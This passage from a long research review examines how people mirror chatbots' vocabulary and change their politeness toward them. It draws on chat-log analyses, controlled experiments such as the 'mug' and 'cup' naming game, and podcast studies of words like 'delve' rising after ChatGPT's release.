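Blevins and colleagues found that models trained only to predict text generally mirrored the other speaker more than versions trained to follow instructions, although the instruction-trained versions repeated more proper names. They suggest that learning to predict text teaches a model to stay close to the text in front of it, while instruction training encourages it to add something new. The finding is some evidence against the idea that mirroring comes from post-training, where people might give better ratings to a model that talks like them. But the experiment did not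 include ChatGPT, so post-training could still have contributed to the mirroring in WildChat. Repeating a user's nouns is also different from sycophancy, because a model can use someone's words to disagree with them.

When a model mirrors its users, it also becomes harder to measure how much the users entrain to the model. If a user writes "mug", ChatGPT repeats it and the user writes it again, the second use raises the user's entrainment score even though the user chose the word first. Some of the 0.141 score for nouns must come from cases like this. Experiments in which a researcher chose the partner's word do not have this problem.

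### Courtesy and commands

People may address a chatbot quite differently from a person, even when they reuse its words. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, analysed 249,834 conversations with Claude from April and May 2026. They classed the user's tone as blunt in 81.5 per cent of conversations, neutral in 11.6 per cent, polite in 5.6 per cent, rude in 0.9 per cent and deferential in 0.4 per cent.

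A model classified the conversations to protect users' privacy. The researchers checked each category by hand on only ten conversations, and revised the model's instructions until its labels matched theirs on all ten. The figures also lack a comparison with how people write to each other, and plenty of people send blunt messages to their colleagues.

Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared customers' messages to human agents with messages to a chatbot based on a language model. They had Claude rate each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to human agents scored 14.5 per cent higher for politeness, 5.3 per cent higher for grammar and 1.4 per cent higher for variety of vocabulary. The two sets of messages did not differ reliably in how informative, clear or emotional they were.

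Zhang and Yu also describe the messages to the chatbot as shorter, but none of their six ratings measured length. They did not randomly assign customers to a person or a chatbot, so the two groups may have had different problems or been in different moods.

People can also become less polite to a chatbot during a session. Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn (2025), in *Mind your manners*, had 1,684 people complete a sequence of typed tasks with an AI and counted the markers of politeness in their messages. Politeness declined over time, with a brief recovery when participants started a second task. It declined faster than in a set of conversations between people, but those conversations came from outside the experiment, so differences in the tasks or participants could explain some of the gap.

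Lazebnik and colleagues randomly assigned the AI a human face, a robot icon or no picture. People stayed polite for longer when the AI looked human, which suggests that courtesy depends partly on how much the AI seems like a person. Younger participants were less polite overall. Frequent AI users also appeared less polite, but after statistical adjustment, daily use was associated with slightly more politeness. This is some evidence against the idea that people become curt simply by using AI frequently.

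In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) compared 1,000 English messages to ChatGPT from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from conversations that users had shared publicly. The share of requests with a "please", a thank-you or a similar politeness marker fell from 16.2 to 10.9 per cent.

As courtesy declined, more people wrote fragments ("translate song") or pasted in material with no instruction. Together, these two kinds of message rose from 8 to 17 per cent. Imperatives such as "Translate the song" fell from 34.1 to 28.0 per cent of requests, and questions such as "Can you translate this song?" fell from 8.5 to 5.2 per cent.

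Users also became less likely to name the action they wanted. The share of task requests that left the action unstated rose from 37 to 52 per cent. This is partly because users sent more follow-up messages such as "Try again" in 2025, but the share also rose among opening messages, from 32 to 45 per cent.

Šekrst and Karlić conclude that users have learned how much ChatGPT can infer. Wu and Cai's model would predict this too, because users have little reason to type "please translate this into English" if "to English" will work as well.

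However, the two samples do not show that any individual changed. ChatGPT had many more users in 2025, and the newcomers may have written this way from the start. People may also share conversations that are unusually funny or successful. In a preliminary sample connected with a Reddit forum about prompting techniques, Šekrst and Karlić found the opposite trends.

People also word their requests more precisely when the stakes are higher. Shao and colleagues rated the precision of Claude users' requests, and the average rating was about a fifth higher for high-stakes tasks, such as those with serious legal or financial consequences, than for trivial ones. This suggests that people write tersely partly because they judge that a task needs little detail.

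People also differ widely in how they address chatbots. Kilian (2026), in *Full Paper at CHIIR 2026*, describes an analysis by David Elsweiler, Christine Elsweiler and Anna Ziegner of 30 dialogues with a cooking assistant that a person was secretly operating. The users fell into four groups, ranging from "hyperpolite" to "hyperefficient", so a single average would describe neither extreme well.

### Reusing words without the courtesy

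People can adopt a chatbot's words and still be curt with it, because they choose their words and their level of courtesy separately. For example, a programmer who normally says "method" might read "function" in ChatGPT's reply and answer "function still broken", adopting ChatGPT's term but not its full sentences or politeness.

Blevins's formula can't detect this difference in manner, because it subtracts each group's usual rate. For example, people might use an article ("a" or "the") in 90 per cent of their messages to colleagues but only 50 per cent of their messages to a chatbot. If both rates rise by three percentage points when the partner has just used an article, both scores are 0.03, even though the messages to the chatbot are much more clipped. Similar scores therefore mean that people respond similarly to what their partner has just written, but their overall style may still differ.

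The two behaviours probably have different causes too. Priming can affect which nouns a user chooses, whatever the user thinks of the chatbot. Šekrst and Karlić use Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's theory that politeness softens the imposition of a request. A user who thinks a chatbot can't feel imposed upon doesn't have this reason to be polite, though many people continue out of habit.

The embassy experiment in *Mind the Style* fits this explanation, since users resembled their chatbots in some categories of words but did not detectably pick up the friendly version's tone. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles* found a similar split in a larger set of 148,484 conversations with AI from mainland China and Hong Kong. Users and AI converged in meaning in about 77 per cent of conversations, but their styles diverged in about 57 per cent.

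None of these logs follows users into their dealings with other people, so they can't show whether curtness towards chatbots carries over.

### The theory of "robotoid humanness"

In August 2026 a theoretical paper by Selcen Ozturkcan and colleagues in *AI & Society* attracted press coverage for claiming that chatbots and service robots could make people more like robots, an effect it calls "robotoid humanness". According to Nautilus' *Are You in Danger of Becoming a Robot?* (2026), the idea is that people who repeatedly deal with sociable machines may adapt to make themselves easier for machines to understand, and that this could eventually change their identity as well as how they communicate.

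Ozturkcan and colleagues base their argument on predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly makes predictions about the world and itself and revises them with experience. On this view, people's sense of who they are depends partly on how others respond to them. Other people respond unpredictably and sometimes disagree, which gives a person reasons to reconsider. The researchers argue that AI systems give more uniform and agreeable feedback, so people may gradually settle into whatever version of themselves gets a smooth response.

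They expect three things to speed this up. Systems that anticipate what people want may leave them fewer real choices. People who let AI write their emails and dating profiles may give up some control over how they present themselves. Getting affirmation from a machine on demand may feel like a relationship, which would give the machine's responses more influence.

The University of Birmingham's press release *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots* describes a paper that is entirely theoretical and involved no tests on people, as Nield (2026) points out in *Interacting With AI Might Make You Act 'More Robot-Like', Researchers Warn*. The press release nevertheless says the research "has found" that customer service robots can reshape how consumers see themselves.

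The theory also conflates mirroring a machine's way of communicating with adjusting to what the machine can handle (audience design), though the two can have opposite effects. In the press release, Ozturkcan says that people may become more robot-like by mirroring a robot. But current chatbots usually write in complete, courteous sentences, so someone who mirrored them would become less terse. Audience design should matter less with fluent machines.

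The logs fit this second point. Šekrst and Karlić found that requests became less explicit between 2023 and 2025, and Zhang and Yu found that customers wrote less grammatically to a chatbot than to a person. Both findings are unexpected if people are trying to make themselves easier for a machine to process. Inci Toral-Manson, one of the paper's authors, told Nautilus that people already change how they speak to voice assistants and how they write job applications for screening software. People expect those systems to misread them, so these examples are weak evidence about fluent chatbots.

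Most messages in the logs ask for information or help with a task, so the logs are not a direct test either. Toral-Manson expects little effect on someone who asks a chatbot about train times twenty times a day, and more on someone who tells it about their day every night. Ozturkcan and colleagues propose experiments to see whether people become clearer, more consistent and more predictable over repeated conversations, especially with machines that seem human. Such experiments would also need to record how the same people talk to their friends, since clearer messages to a chatbot might only mean that they had learned to use it.

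## Experiments on word choices that outlast the conversation

Researchers at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand ran an early test of whether people keep using a machine's words after interacting with it. *Persistent Lexical Entrainment in HRI* (human-robot interaction), by Brandstetter, Sandoval and colleagues (2017), compared a robot's influence on people's vocabulary with a human peer's, both during an interaction and after it. Jürgen Brandstetter's doctoral thesis, *The Power of Robot Groups*, describes what appears to be the same experiment. Participants joined a mixed group of people and robots in which a robot tried to influence their choice of words, and the researchers measured their language afterwards with no robot in the room.

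Participants kept using the robot's words after the conversation. A human peer had a similar but stronger effect. With either peer, people who scored higher on the personality trait of openness to experience were more likely to adopt unusual terms. Brandstetter and colleagues concluded that people do not borrow a robot's words merely to be understood. Audience design, or choosing words to suit the listener, could explain the lasting effect only if participants thought the robot's words would be clearer to other people too.

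According to the thesis, the robot also changed people's attitudes to an object by using a synonym for it that had positive or negative connotations.

Robots did not have this influence in every experiment. In *Participants conform to humans but not to humanoid robots* (Beckner, Racz and colleagues, 2016), people forming the past tenses of English verbs followed human peers but not robots. Brandstetter reported the same contrast in an earlier experiment on peer pressure and concluded that participants had not felt part of the robots' group.

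### Twelve rounds with a chatbot

Yakura and colleagues ran their experiment with "mug" and "cup" in April 2026. They recruited 500 people online and excluded four who reported a colour vision deficiency, leaving 496. About nine in ten spoke English as their first language, and nearly all had used a chatbot before. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their plans beforehand so that they could not adjust them to fit the results.

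The researchers chose 18 pairs of everyday synonyms, such as "couch" and "sofa", "fix" and "repair", and "shiny" and "glossy". Each participant's game used nine randomly chosen pairs, three each of nouns, verbs and adjectives. The set of synonyms the chatbot used was also assigned at random, so one person's chatbot always said "mug", "repair" and "fractured", while another's said "cup", "fix" and "cracked".

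In each of 12 rounds, the participant saw six cartoon images and had to identify the one the chatbot was looking at. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, answered questions about its image, using its assigned words for an object, an action and a quality in the picture. After choosing an image and learning whether the choice was right, the participant described the correct image aloud.

Participants then spent three minutes on number and pattern puzzles. Next, without the chatbot, they saw three new sets of images and described one highlighted image from each, supposedly for another player who would try to identify it in a future game. The three images gave participants one chance to use a word from each pair. Finally, they looked at nine pictures and chose the word they preferred from each pair.

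| Stage | Chatbot's word | Other word | Chatbot's word as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions during the game | 61% | 17% | 78% |
| Descriptions of new images afterwards | 58% | 23% | 72% |
| Choice between the two words | 63% | 37% | 63% |

The percentages for the descriptions don't add up to 100 because a description could contain both words or neither. The gap between use of the chatbot's word and the other word was 44 percentage points during the game and 36 afterwards (calculated before rounding), so most of the effect remained after the puzzles. The effect held for nouns, verbs and adjectives.

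The chatbot's word had less of an advantage when people saw both words side by side. This makes sense if the chatbot mainly made its word easier to recall, since people don't have to recall a word that is already on the screen.

Yakura and colleagues can attribute the difference to the chatbot because they assigned participants at random. People who already said "mug" were as likely to get a chatbot that said "cup" as one that said "mug", so the two groups began with the same habits, apart from chance differences that the statistical tests take into account. What one group said therefore shows what the other would have said if its chatbot had used different words.

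The researchers also told the chatbot never to repeat a participant's synonym. If someone asked about a cup, a chatbot assigned "mug" had to call it a mug. This rules out the chatbot mirroring the participant's words, which complicates the analysis of chat logs.

But it also makes the experiment less like everyday use. An ordinary assistant would often say "cup" too, so the user would have no new word to adopt. A partner who keeps answering "mug" may also seem to be correcting the user, which could add to the pressure to switch.

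Before the final task, Yakura and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed anything about the chatbot's language. Only 15 of the 496 (3 per cent) reported noticing the pattern, and most of those attributed it to regional or stylistic variation. The researchers infer that people adopted the words without meaning to. Some participants may have noticed a word and not thought it worth mentioning, but the 15 who reported the pattern are far too few to account for the effect.

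Yakura and colleagues attribute the effect to entrenchment in long-term memory. The experiment provides only weak support for this, because priming might also last through three minutes of puzzles. Participants may also have been repeating their own earlier speech as much as the chatbot's, since each of the chatbot's words came up in four rounds and they had already said a typical word aloud two or three times.

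The later listener was also imaginary, and supposedly a player of the same game, so participants could reasonably have assumed that words that had worked in the game would suit this listener. Brennan and Clark's speakers often dropped an old term only after a new partner reacted to it. The participants here got no reaction, so the 58 per cent may reflect what people try first rather than what they would settle on in a conversation.

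Participants also had little reason to avoid switching words. The researchers chose pairs in which both words were familiar and about equally formal, so saying "mug" instead of "cup" would not make anyone sound pompous. People might resist a word that sounded pompous, or adopt it more readily if they thought it sounded impressive. The experiment can't show which, although the same researchers' podcast analysis covers more distinctive words such as "delve".

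### Traces of a chatbot's style in an interview

In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) used a real listener and let people speak freely. They note that participants in the 2017 robot study had to choose names for symbols, and that such tasks may exaggerate how much people borrow words.

In the first experiment, 97 people, most of them students, used GPT-4o to write replies to five customer complaints, such as one about films that kept buffering. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a chatbot that wrote either warmly or in a formal corporate style. Each participant then spent about five minutes in a face-to-face interview about how they and a team would handle complaints. The interviewer did not know which style the participant's chatbot had used.

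Anyone who has just answered complaints is likely to say "response" and "please", whatever the chatbot's style. To account for this, Riedl and colleagues counted how many words in each participant's utterances had also appeared in the text from that participant's chatbot. They then did the same count for each utterance using text in the other style that a randomly chosen participant had seen, and repeated this 2,000 times.

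Words common to both styles should contribute about equally to the two counts. A word such as "sorry" can make the counts differ, because 35 people saw it from the warm chatbot and only 3 saw it from the formal one. In contrast, 32 people saw "regarding" from the formal chatbot and 3 saw it from the warm one.

On average, an utterance shared 3.00 words with the speaker's own chatbot and 2.79 with a chatbot in the other style (p = 0.0185), a difference of about one word in every five utterances. The result was similar when the researchers left out remarks that mentioned the AI.

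In a second analysis, which adjusted for utterance length and differences between speakers, the increase was 16 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 36 per cent, so the true effect could be tiny. Riedl and colleagues say the increase amounts to roughly one extra word in a typical 20-word utterance. That looks too high, since 16 per cent of about three shared words is only about half a word.

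Participants may also have learned the chatbot's approach to complaints as well as its words. Someone who has spent a session writing apologetic replies may tell the interviewer that a good reply starts with "sorry". This is different from picking up a word like "mug" without noticing, but Riedl and colleagues count it as part of the effect because they want to know whether AI changes how people think about a task as well as how they talk about it.

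The comparison doesn't fully rule out that participants influenced their chatbots' wording. A chatbot's text depends partly on its user's requests, and participants wrote roughly one request of their own for each complaint. If someone typed "refund", the chatbot probably wrote "refund" too, and the participant may have said it again in the interview. This would increase the overlap between the participant and their own chatbot even if the chatbot had no influence on them. The researchers could avoid this by listing words typical of each style in advance and checking whether the two groups used them at different rates.

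Participants also wrote down what strategies a customer service team should adopt, before and after using the chatbot. If the chatbot's style had changed their thinking, people who had used the same style should have given later answers that were unusually similar in meaning. The test detected no such similarity (p = 0.442), but the answers were short and varied a lot between people, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

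### A voice assistant in a team

In the second experiment, Riedl and colleagues had 69 people in 20 teams of three or four work on a puzzle by video call for 40 minutes. The puzzle shows treasure chests under various curses, and players have to find the rule behind each curse. For example, a chest has the "octopus curse" if its gems are not touching. Many of the symbols have no standard name, so teams had to agree on what to call them.

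A voice introduced as an AI "Puzzle Master" gave a pre-recorded clue every five to seven minutes and could not respond to the players. The researchers varied whether the clues were helpful and whether the voice was robotic or a human actor's. Five teams worked under each of the four combinations.

One team called the gems "diamonds" seven times in the first fifteen minutes. Then a clue included the word "gems", and the team used that word in its next eight references. Another team kept saying "heartbreak" for a curse that the assistant called "quadruple bypass", even though the team trusted the assistant and had received a helpful clue about that curse.

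Teams would have agreed on some terms without any assistant, so Riedl and colleagues compared teams' words for the thing named in a clue with their words for things not mentioned in it. If a team starts saying "duel" right after the clue about the duel, while its names for the other curses stay the same, the clue is the likely cause.

On average, a clue raised teams' use of the assistant's term for a curse by 6 percentage points. When the assistant sounded human, the rise was about 15 points if it was helpful and 11 if it was unhelpful. When it sounded robotic, the rise was 6 points if it was helpful and essentially zero if it was unhelpful.

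The researchers also tracked two words less important to the solution, "gems" and "symbols". Teams with an unhelpful assistant moved towards its terms for these by about 11 points, while teams with a helpful one moved away by 16. Riedl and colleagues conclude that people can resist a distrusted assistant's terms for the main problem while still picking up its minor ones. That would not explain why teams moved away from a helpful assistant's terms, and two words are limited evidence.

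The assistant also affected what teams paid attention to. They talked more about a curse just after the assistant mentioned it than at other times (estimated effect 0.35 in the same type of analysis). This is unsurprising because clues are meant to direct attention, but unhelpful clues had the same effect.

The assistant was on the call throughout, so these results do not show that its influence outlasts the interaction. All the team members had also just heard the same clue, so they could safely use its wording and expect to be understood, even if it had no lasting effect on anyone's memory.

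After the puzzle, members rated statements such as "my team knows specific strategies for completing various tasks". Riedl and colleagues treated similar ratings within a team as a sign of shared understanding. When the assistant was helpful, teammates' ratings were about equally similar whether it sounded human or robotic. When it was unhelpful, their ratings were less similar if it sounded human and more similar if it sounded robotic.

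Riedl and colleagues judged social cohesion partly from pronouns, because groups that use them often tend to be closer. Among teams whose assistant sounded human, "we" was the most common pronoun when the assistant was helpful and rare when it was unhelpful. Cohesion appeared strongest where the assistant was unhelpful and sounded robotic. The researchers suggest that these teams easily treated the assistant as an outsider and united against it, and that a human voice made an assistant harder to exclude. Across all teams, 77 per cent of participants said the assistant was not part of the team.

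The evidence for these social effects is weak. With five teams in each group, one unusually friendly or quarrelsome team could change the results. The test of shared understanding treated the 69 members as independent cases, even though agreement is a property of a team. Its reported p-value of 0.041 is also inconsistent with its F statistic, since 5.5 with 3 and 65 degrees of freedom corresponds to a p-value of about 0.002. Because every team had an assistant, the experiment can't show whether any version of the assistant made a team more or less cohesive than it would have been without one.

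Riedl and colleagues think that other kinds of communication, such as written instructions, would probably have similar effects. A recording that can't respond to anyone is more like written instructions than ChatGPT, so this experiment provides little evidence about the effects of conversing with a machine.

### What a test over weeks would need

Another experiment used a longer delay. *Lexical alignment persists across a 12 h interval* describes a picture-naming game played in two sessions. Participants thought their partner was a person in the next cubicle, but a script supplied the partner's words, including names that people don't usually prefer. The partner still influenced participants' choice of names 12 hours later, whether they had slept or stayed awake in between.

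This is better evidence of lasting memory than an effect that lasts through three minutes of puzzles. But participants played the same game in both sessions, so returning to it may have reminded them of the words. They also believed the words came from a person.

How long people keep a word affects how far it can spread. In *Robots will dominate the use of our language*, Brandstetter and Bartneck (2017) simulated a social network in which some people owned robots. When 11 per cent of people had one, 95 per cent ended up using the robots' words. Robots had less influence when their owners were well connected, because those owners also heard words from many other people.

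Yakura and colleagues simulated 2,000 speakers, each of whom could copy a word from about six others. They added a source that never changed its word and linked it to up to 10 per cent of the speakers, as a popular chatbot might be. The word spread much further from this source than from a speaker with six contacts who also never changed words, and it reached speakers with no direct link to the source. In a model like this, speakers keep a word until they copy another one or, occasionally, revert to an earlier preference. If real users stop using a word they picked up from a chatbot, such as "mug", within an hour, they will have little chance to pass it on.

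To measure how long word choices last, researchers could randomly vary the vocabulary of an assistant that people already use for their own purposes. For several weeks, the assistant would favour "mug" with some people and "cup" with others, and the researchers would count how often each person saw the favoured word. They would record everyone's speech beforehand, then again a day, a week and a month after the assistant returned to normal. If the effect disappeared within a day, leftover priming would be the likely explanation. If it lasted a month and was stronger in people who had seen the word more often, that would support entrenchment.

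Researchers would also need to take measurements during the weeks of use, because people may not borrow more phrases with more exposure. In *A Long-Term Study of Young Children's Rapport, Social Emulation, and Language Learning*, preschool children told stories over repeated sessions with a robot. Children in one of the two groups used fewer of the robot's phrases per story in the second half of the study, while the other group's use did not change significantly.

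The listener in the later recordings should be a real person who doesn't know which word the participant's assistant favoured and doesn't say either word first. They should talk away from the screen and about a different topic, so that nothing reminds the participant of the assistant's words. Some listeners could then start using the other word, to test whether participants whose assistant said "mug" keep saying it when a colleague says "cup".

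A third group could read the same text without conversing with the assistant. If they picked up just as many words, the effect would not depend on conversation. The test should also include words that differ in formality or connotation, because people may care more about how those words make them sound.

Such a test would probably need many more people, since the effect is likely to shrink over time. Suppose each participant describes one picture, and researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Detecting a gap as large as the one Yakura and colleagues found after the puzzles would require fewer than 30 people in each group, but detecting a difference between 50 per cent in one group and 55 per cent in the other would require about 1,560 in each. Showing each person several pictures would reduce these numbers. Waiting for the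 words to come up naturally would be much slower, because people can go days without mentioning a mug.

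## Changes in public speech and writing since ChatGPT

Researchers study whether whole populations now speak or write differently by comparing public speech and writing from before and after 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Experiments can show that people keep using a chatbot's words for a few minutes, but not whether whole populations have changed.

Some words have become far more common in academic writing. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) tracks 80 words in the full texts of articles from MDPI, a scientific publisher. The share of articles containing "underscores" rose from 0.8 per cent in 2021 to 22.8 per cent in 2025.

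This doesn't show that scientists have changed their own vocabulary, because a writer can paste in a sentence from ChatGPT or have it edit a draft. Models also edit heavily. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares essay revisions by people and three language models. People kept most of their original vocabulary, while one model changed the mix of words nearly three times as much as people did.

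Unscripted speech is a better test than scripted speech of whether people themselves have changed, because the speaker has to produce every word. If podcast guests say "delve" in conversation more often than they used to, the word has become part of how they talk, wherever they got it from. This test requires researchers to separate unscripted speech from scripts read aloud.

### How the podcast study works

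Yakura and colleagues, who ran the experiment with "mug" and "cup", also searched podcasts for words that ChatGPT uses especially often. The July 2026 version of their study covers more episodes than an earlier version and filters more strictly for spontaneous speech, so its figures differ from those first published.

They began by measuring which words ChatGPT favours. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo edit more than 18,000 scientific abstracts, using prompts such as "Please polish this text". They then compared how many abstracts contained each word before and after editing. The result is the word's GPT score:

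GPT score = ln(odds that an edited text contains the word) − ln(odds that an original contains it)

The odds are the share of texts with the word divided by the share without it. A word that appears in 1 in 1,000 originals and 50 in 1,000 edited versions would score about 4. "Delve" scored highest, at above 4. "Boast", "meticulous", "underscore" and "comprehend" all scored above 2.5. Nobody knows what mix of models, prompts and texts people used, so the researchers calculated each score under 1,000 random mixes and took the median.

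Next, to get spontaneous speech, they started with 1,407,131 English-language podcast episodes from January 2017 to April 2026. They kept the 931,450 that had at least two speakers and four exchanges in a ten-minute slice from the middle.

Two people can still read from a script, so three assistants listened to clips from 399 episodes and rated how spontaneous they sounded, based on hesitations, repetitions and corrections. A program trained on these ratings, with an accuracy of about 90 per cent, then rated the remaining episodes. In all, 824,634 episodes passed, totalling 737,083 hours of audio.

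The researchers transcribed every episode with the same software. In YouTube's own transcripts, "um" had suddenly become more common around May 2020, probably because YouTube changed its transcription software. They also had a language model check the sense of the words they were tracking, so that mentions of Taylor Swift, for example, would not count as uses of "swift".

The hardest step was estimating how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. Words become more and less common anyway, so a comparison with earlier years isn't enough. Yakura and colleagues used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words whose combined frequency had followed that of "delve" over the six years before ChatGPT's release. The words with the most weight were "arc" (24 per cent), "dose" (20 per cent), "convey" (16 per cent), "trauma" (12 per cent) and "Mars" (11 per cent).

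The researchers compared "delve" with "Mars" instead of "explore" because someone who picks up "delve" may say "explore" less, which would make "explore" a misleading guide to what would have happened otherwise. They excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", as well as words that GPT models strongly overuse or underuse.

The estimated effect of ChatGPT is the gap that opens between the word and its control after the release. To see how large a gap could arise by chance, Yakura and colleagues repeated the procedure with each of 100 control words in place of "delve". In science and technology podcasts, "delve" diverged from its control more than any of the 100 words did from theirs, relative to how closely each had matched its control before the release.

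### How much speech changed

The results for "delve" varied widely between types of podcast. The table gives the share of episodes containing the word, compared with its synthetic control, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Podcasts | 13–18 months after release | November 2025 to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
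| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
| General sample | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |
| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |

The early rise is clear only in science and technology. The estimates for education and business are also fairly large, but the interval for education includes zero and the one for business just reaches zero. In the general sample, the data are compatible with no change. The evidence is therefore much stronger for people who discuss science and technology in public than for English speakers in general.

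Even a 44 per cent rise is small in absolute terms, because "delve" is a rare word. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) found that speakers on science and technology podcasts used it 2.93 times per million words before 2022. The table below applies a 44 per cent rise to that rate, assuming people speak 150 words a minute.

| Illustration | Before | After a 44% rise |
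|---|---|---|
| Uses per million words | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Uses in 1,000 hours of talk | 26 | 38 |
| Average time between uses | 38 hours | 26 hours |

A thousand hours of conversation would contain about twelve more uses of "delve" than before ChatGPT, and few listeners would notice. This is only a rough estimate, because Yakura and colleagues counted episodes containing the word rather than individual uses.

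They also tested 3,535 words to see whether ChatGPT's favourites had risen more than others. For each word, they fitted a line to the monthly gap between the word and its control, and let the line bend at the release:

gap = a + b × (time) + c × (time since the release)

The last term is zero before the release, so *c* measures how much the trend changed afterwards. Of the 36 words with the highest GPT scores, 28 had a positive *c*, and the 95 per cent interval excluded zero for 13 of them. The other 8 had a negative *c*, and the interval excluded zero for 2 of them.

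The average value of *c* for the 36 words was 0.030, compared with 0.004 for all the words tested. Since the gap is on a base-10 logarithmic scale, 0.030 means that use of these words grew about 7 per cent a year faster, relative to the controls, than it had before. Over 18 months that adds up to about 11 per cent. Yakura and colleagues also report a median peak of about 50 per cent above the controls, which is higher partly because it uses each word's highest point.

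Randomly shuffling the GPT scores among the words rarely produced an average above 0.013 for the top 36. The average was still 0.027 without "delve", so the result didn't depend on that word.

Changes in speech did not always match changes in writing. "Underscore" had the largest proportional rise of any word family in the MDPI articles, but it was one of the two words that clearly fell in podcasts.

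Podcast speakers also showed no sign of dropping the words that ChatGPT avoids. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports that plain words such as "good" and "happen" have declined in scientific papers. This difference makes sense if the change in papers comes from editing. Editing usually replaces one word with another, while a speaker can learn "meticulous" and still say "careful".

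### The rise and fall of "delve"

In podcasts, the gap between "delve" and its control peaked around mid-2024 and then shrank. By the winter of 2025–26, "delve" was below its control in every category, although the interval for the gap excluded zero only in the general sample. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed elevated.

One possible reason is that people began to avoid "delve" once journalists and social media users had made it known as a sign of AI writing. Another is that newer models used it less, so people had fewer chances to pick it up. When GPT-3.5 Turbo edited abstracts from arXiv, an online archive of research papers, it multiplied the odds of "delve" appearing by about 380. The figure was 100 for GPT-4 Turbo, 40 for GPT-4o, and 0.7 for GPT-5, released in 2025. GPT-5's editing therefore made "delve" slightly less likely to appear than in the human originals.

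The timing of changes in written abstracts suggests that researchers began avoiding words associated with ChatGPT. In *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025), Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta show that "delve" and "intricate" became less common in arXiv abstracts after March and April 2024, just when researchers had identified them as typical of ChatGPT. "Significant", which ChatGPT also uses often but less conspicuously, kept becoming more common. A change of model seems unlikely to explain the fall in "delve", because GPT-4o did not replace GPT-3.5 for free users until May and still used the word heavily. Researchers may have deleted it from their drafts or told ChatGPT not to use it.

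The timing of the peak in speech doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because GPT-4o had just become free and "delve" was becoming notorious at the same time. The size of the decline is more informative. If people had merely encountered "delve" less often, its use should have drifted back towards the old level. A fall below that level suggests that people were avoiding it.

However, "delve" fell most clearly in the general sample, where it had never clearly risen, and the estimate for sports was similar. People who never adopted the word could still have learned to avoid it. But the synthetic controls may also have become less reliable by then. Yakura and colleagues matched them to speech from 2016 to 2022, and a mix of "arc", "dose" and "Mars" would not necessarily keep tracking "delve" for three more years.

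The persistence of "boast" and "meticulous" also fits the avoidance explanation, since they attracted less attention and people can hardly avoid a habit they haven't noticed. GPT-5 no longer overuses most of the words that were typical of earlier models, so reduced exposure alone might have brought these two down as well, though perhaps not within a few months. The avoidance explanation would also fit the experiment with "mug" and "cup", in which hardly anyone noticed the chatbot's choice of words.

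### A second study of podcasts

Anderson and colleagues took a simpler approach. For each of 17 popular science and technology podcasts, they collected equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022, a total of 1,326 episodes and 22.1 million words. They searched for 34 words that earlier studies had linked to AI. Only 20 of these occurred at all, which shows how formal many of ChatGPT's characteristic words are.

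Of the 20 words, 14 became more common and 6 less common. "Surpass", "boast", "strategically", "align" and "significant" rose by statistically significant amounts, while "realm" and "crucial" fell. "Delve" rose by 47 per cent, close to Yakura and colleagues' estimate, but the word was so rare that the increase could have been due to chance.

Anderson and colleagues also tracked synonyms of the AI-associated words, such as "explore", "investigate" and "examine" for "delve". Of the 87 synonyms that occurred, 42 became more frequent and 45 became less frequent, with no significant change overall, while the AI-associated words rose significantly on average. This suggests a change in word choice rather than subject matter, because if podcasters had spent more time talking about investigations, the synonyms should have risen too. "Align" is a likely exception, because people increasingly talk about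 aligning AI with human values.

Use of the average word rose, but total use of the 20 words rose by only 4 per cent. Their published frequencies add up to about 214 uses per million words before 2022 and 223 afterwards. The largest percentage rises were mostly in rare words, and falls in common ones such as "crucial" and "realm" cancelled out much of the increase.

The two studies also disagree about individual words. Yakura and colleagues found that "crucial" and "groundbreaking" had clearly risen relative to their controls, but both words became less common in the podcasts that Anderson and colleagues studied. The evidence for a tendency across many words is therefore stronger than the evidence for any one of them.

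### Other explanations for the change in speech

Anderson and colleagues point out that many of ChatGPT's typical words were already becoming more common, and that models may have learned to favour them from human feedback during post-training. ChatGPT may therefore have sped up an existing change, or only coincided with it.

To test this, Yakura and colleagues repeated their analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in other months. Twenty-eight of these false dates were early enough that the 18 months after them ended before the real release. At those dates, the average change in trend for the 36 top-scoring words was close to zero (0.0004), compared with 0.033 at the true date. It was highest, at 0.042, when they set the date at September 2023, which suggests that the change sped up some months after the release.

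This test is less decisive than it looks because the 18-month periods overlap heavily and so provide far fewer than 28 independent checks. The researchers also appear to have used the same synthetic controls throughout. They had fitted those controls to the whole period before the release, so the gaps at the false dates were bound to stay fairly small.

The comparison based on shuffled GPT scores avoids this second weakness because all 3,535 words went through the same fitting. It shows that use of the words ChatGPT favoured most rose more than use of other words. It can't rule out that some of them would have become more common in 2023 anyway, but for a separate fashion to explain the result, it would have had to arrive at the same time as ChatGPT and affect many of the words ChatGPT favoured.

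A change in who makes podcasts could have a similar effect. If more academics started podcasts after 2022, "meticulous" might become more common even if nobody changed how they spoke. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a human–computer interaction conference, raises the same problem for writing, where a word can become more common because new authors use it or because existing authors change their habits.

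The podcast episodes that Yakura and colleagues studied came from 38,294 shows, half of which contributed five episodes or fewer. The researchers checked whether a few shows were responsible for the rise in "delve". The word's rate in science and technology podcasts rose by a factor of about 1.5 with or without the ten shows that used it most. The rise could still reflect a broader change in the kinds of people who appear on podcasts.

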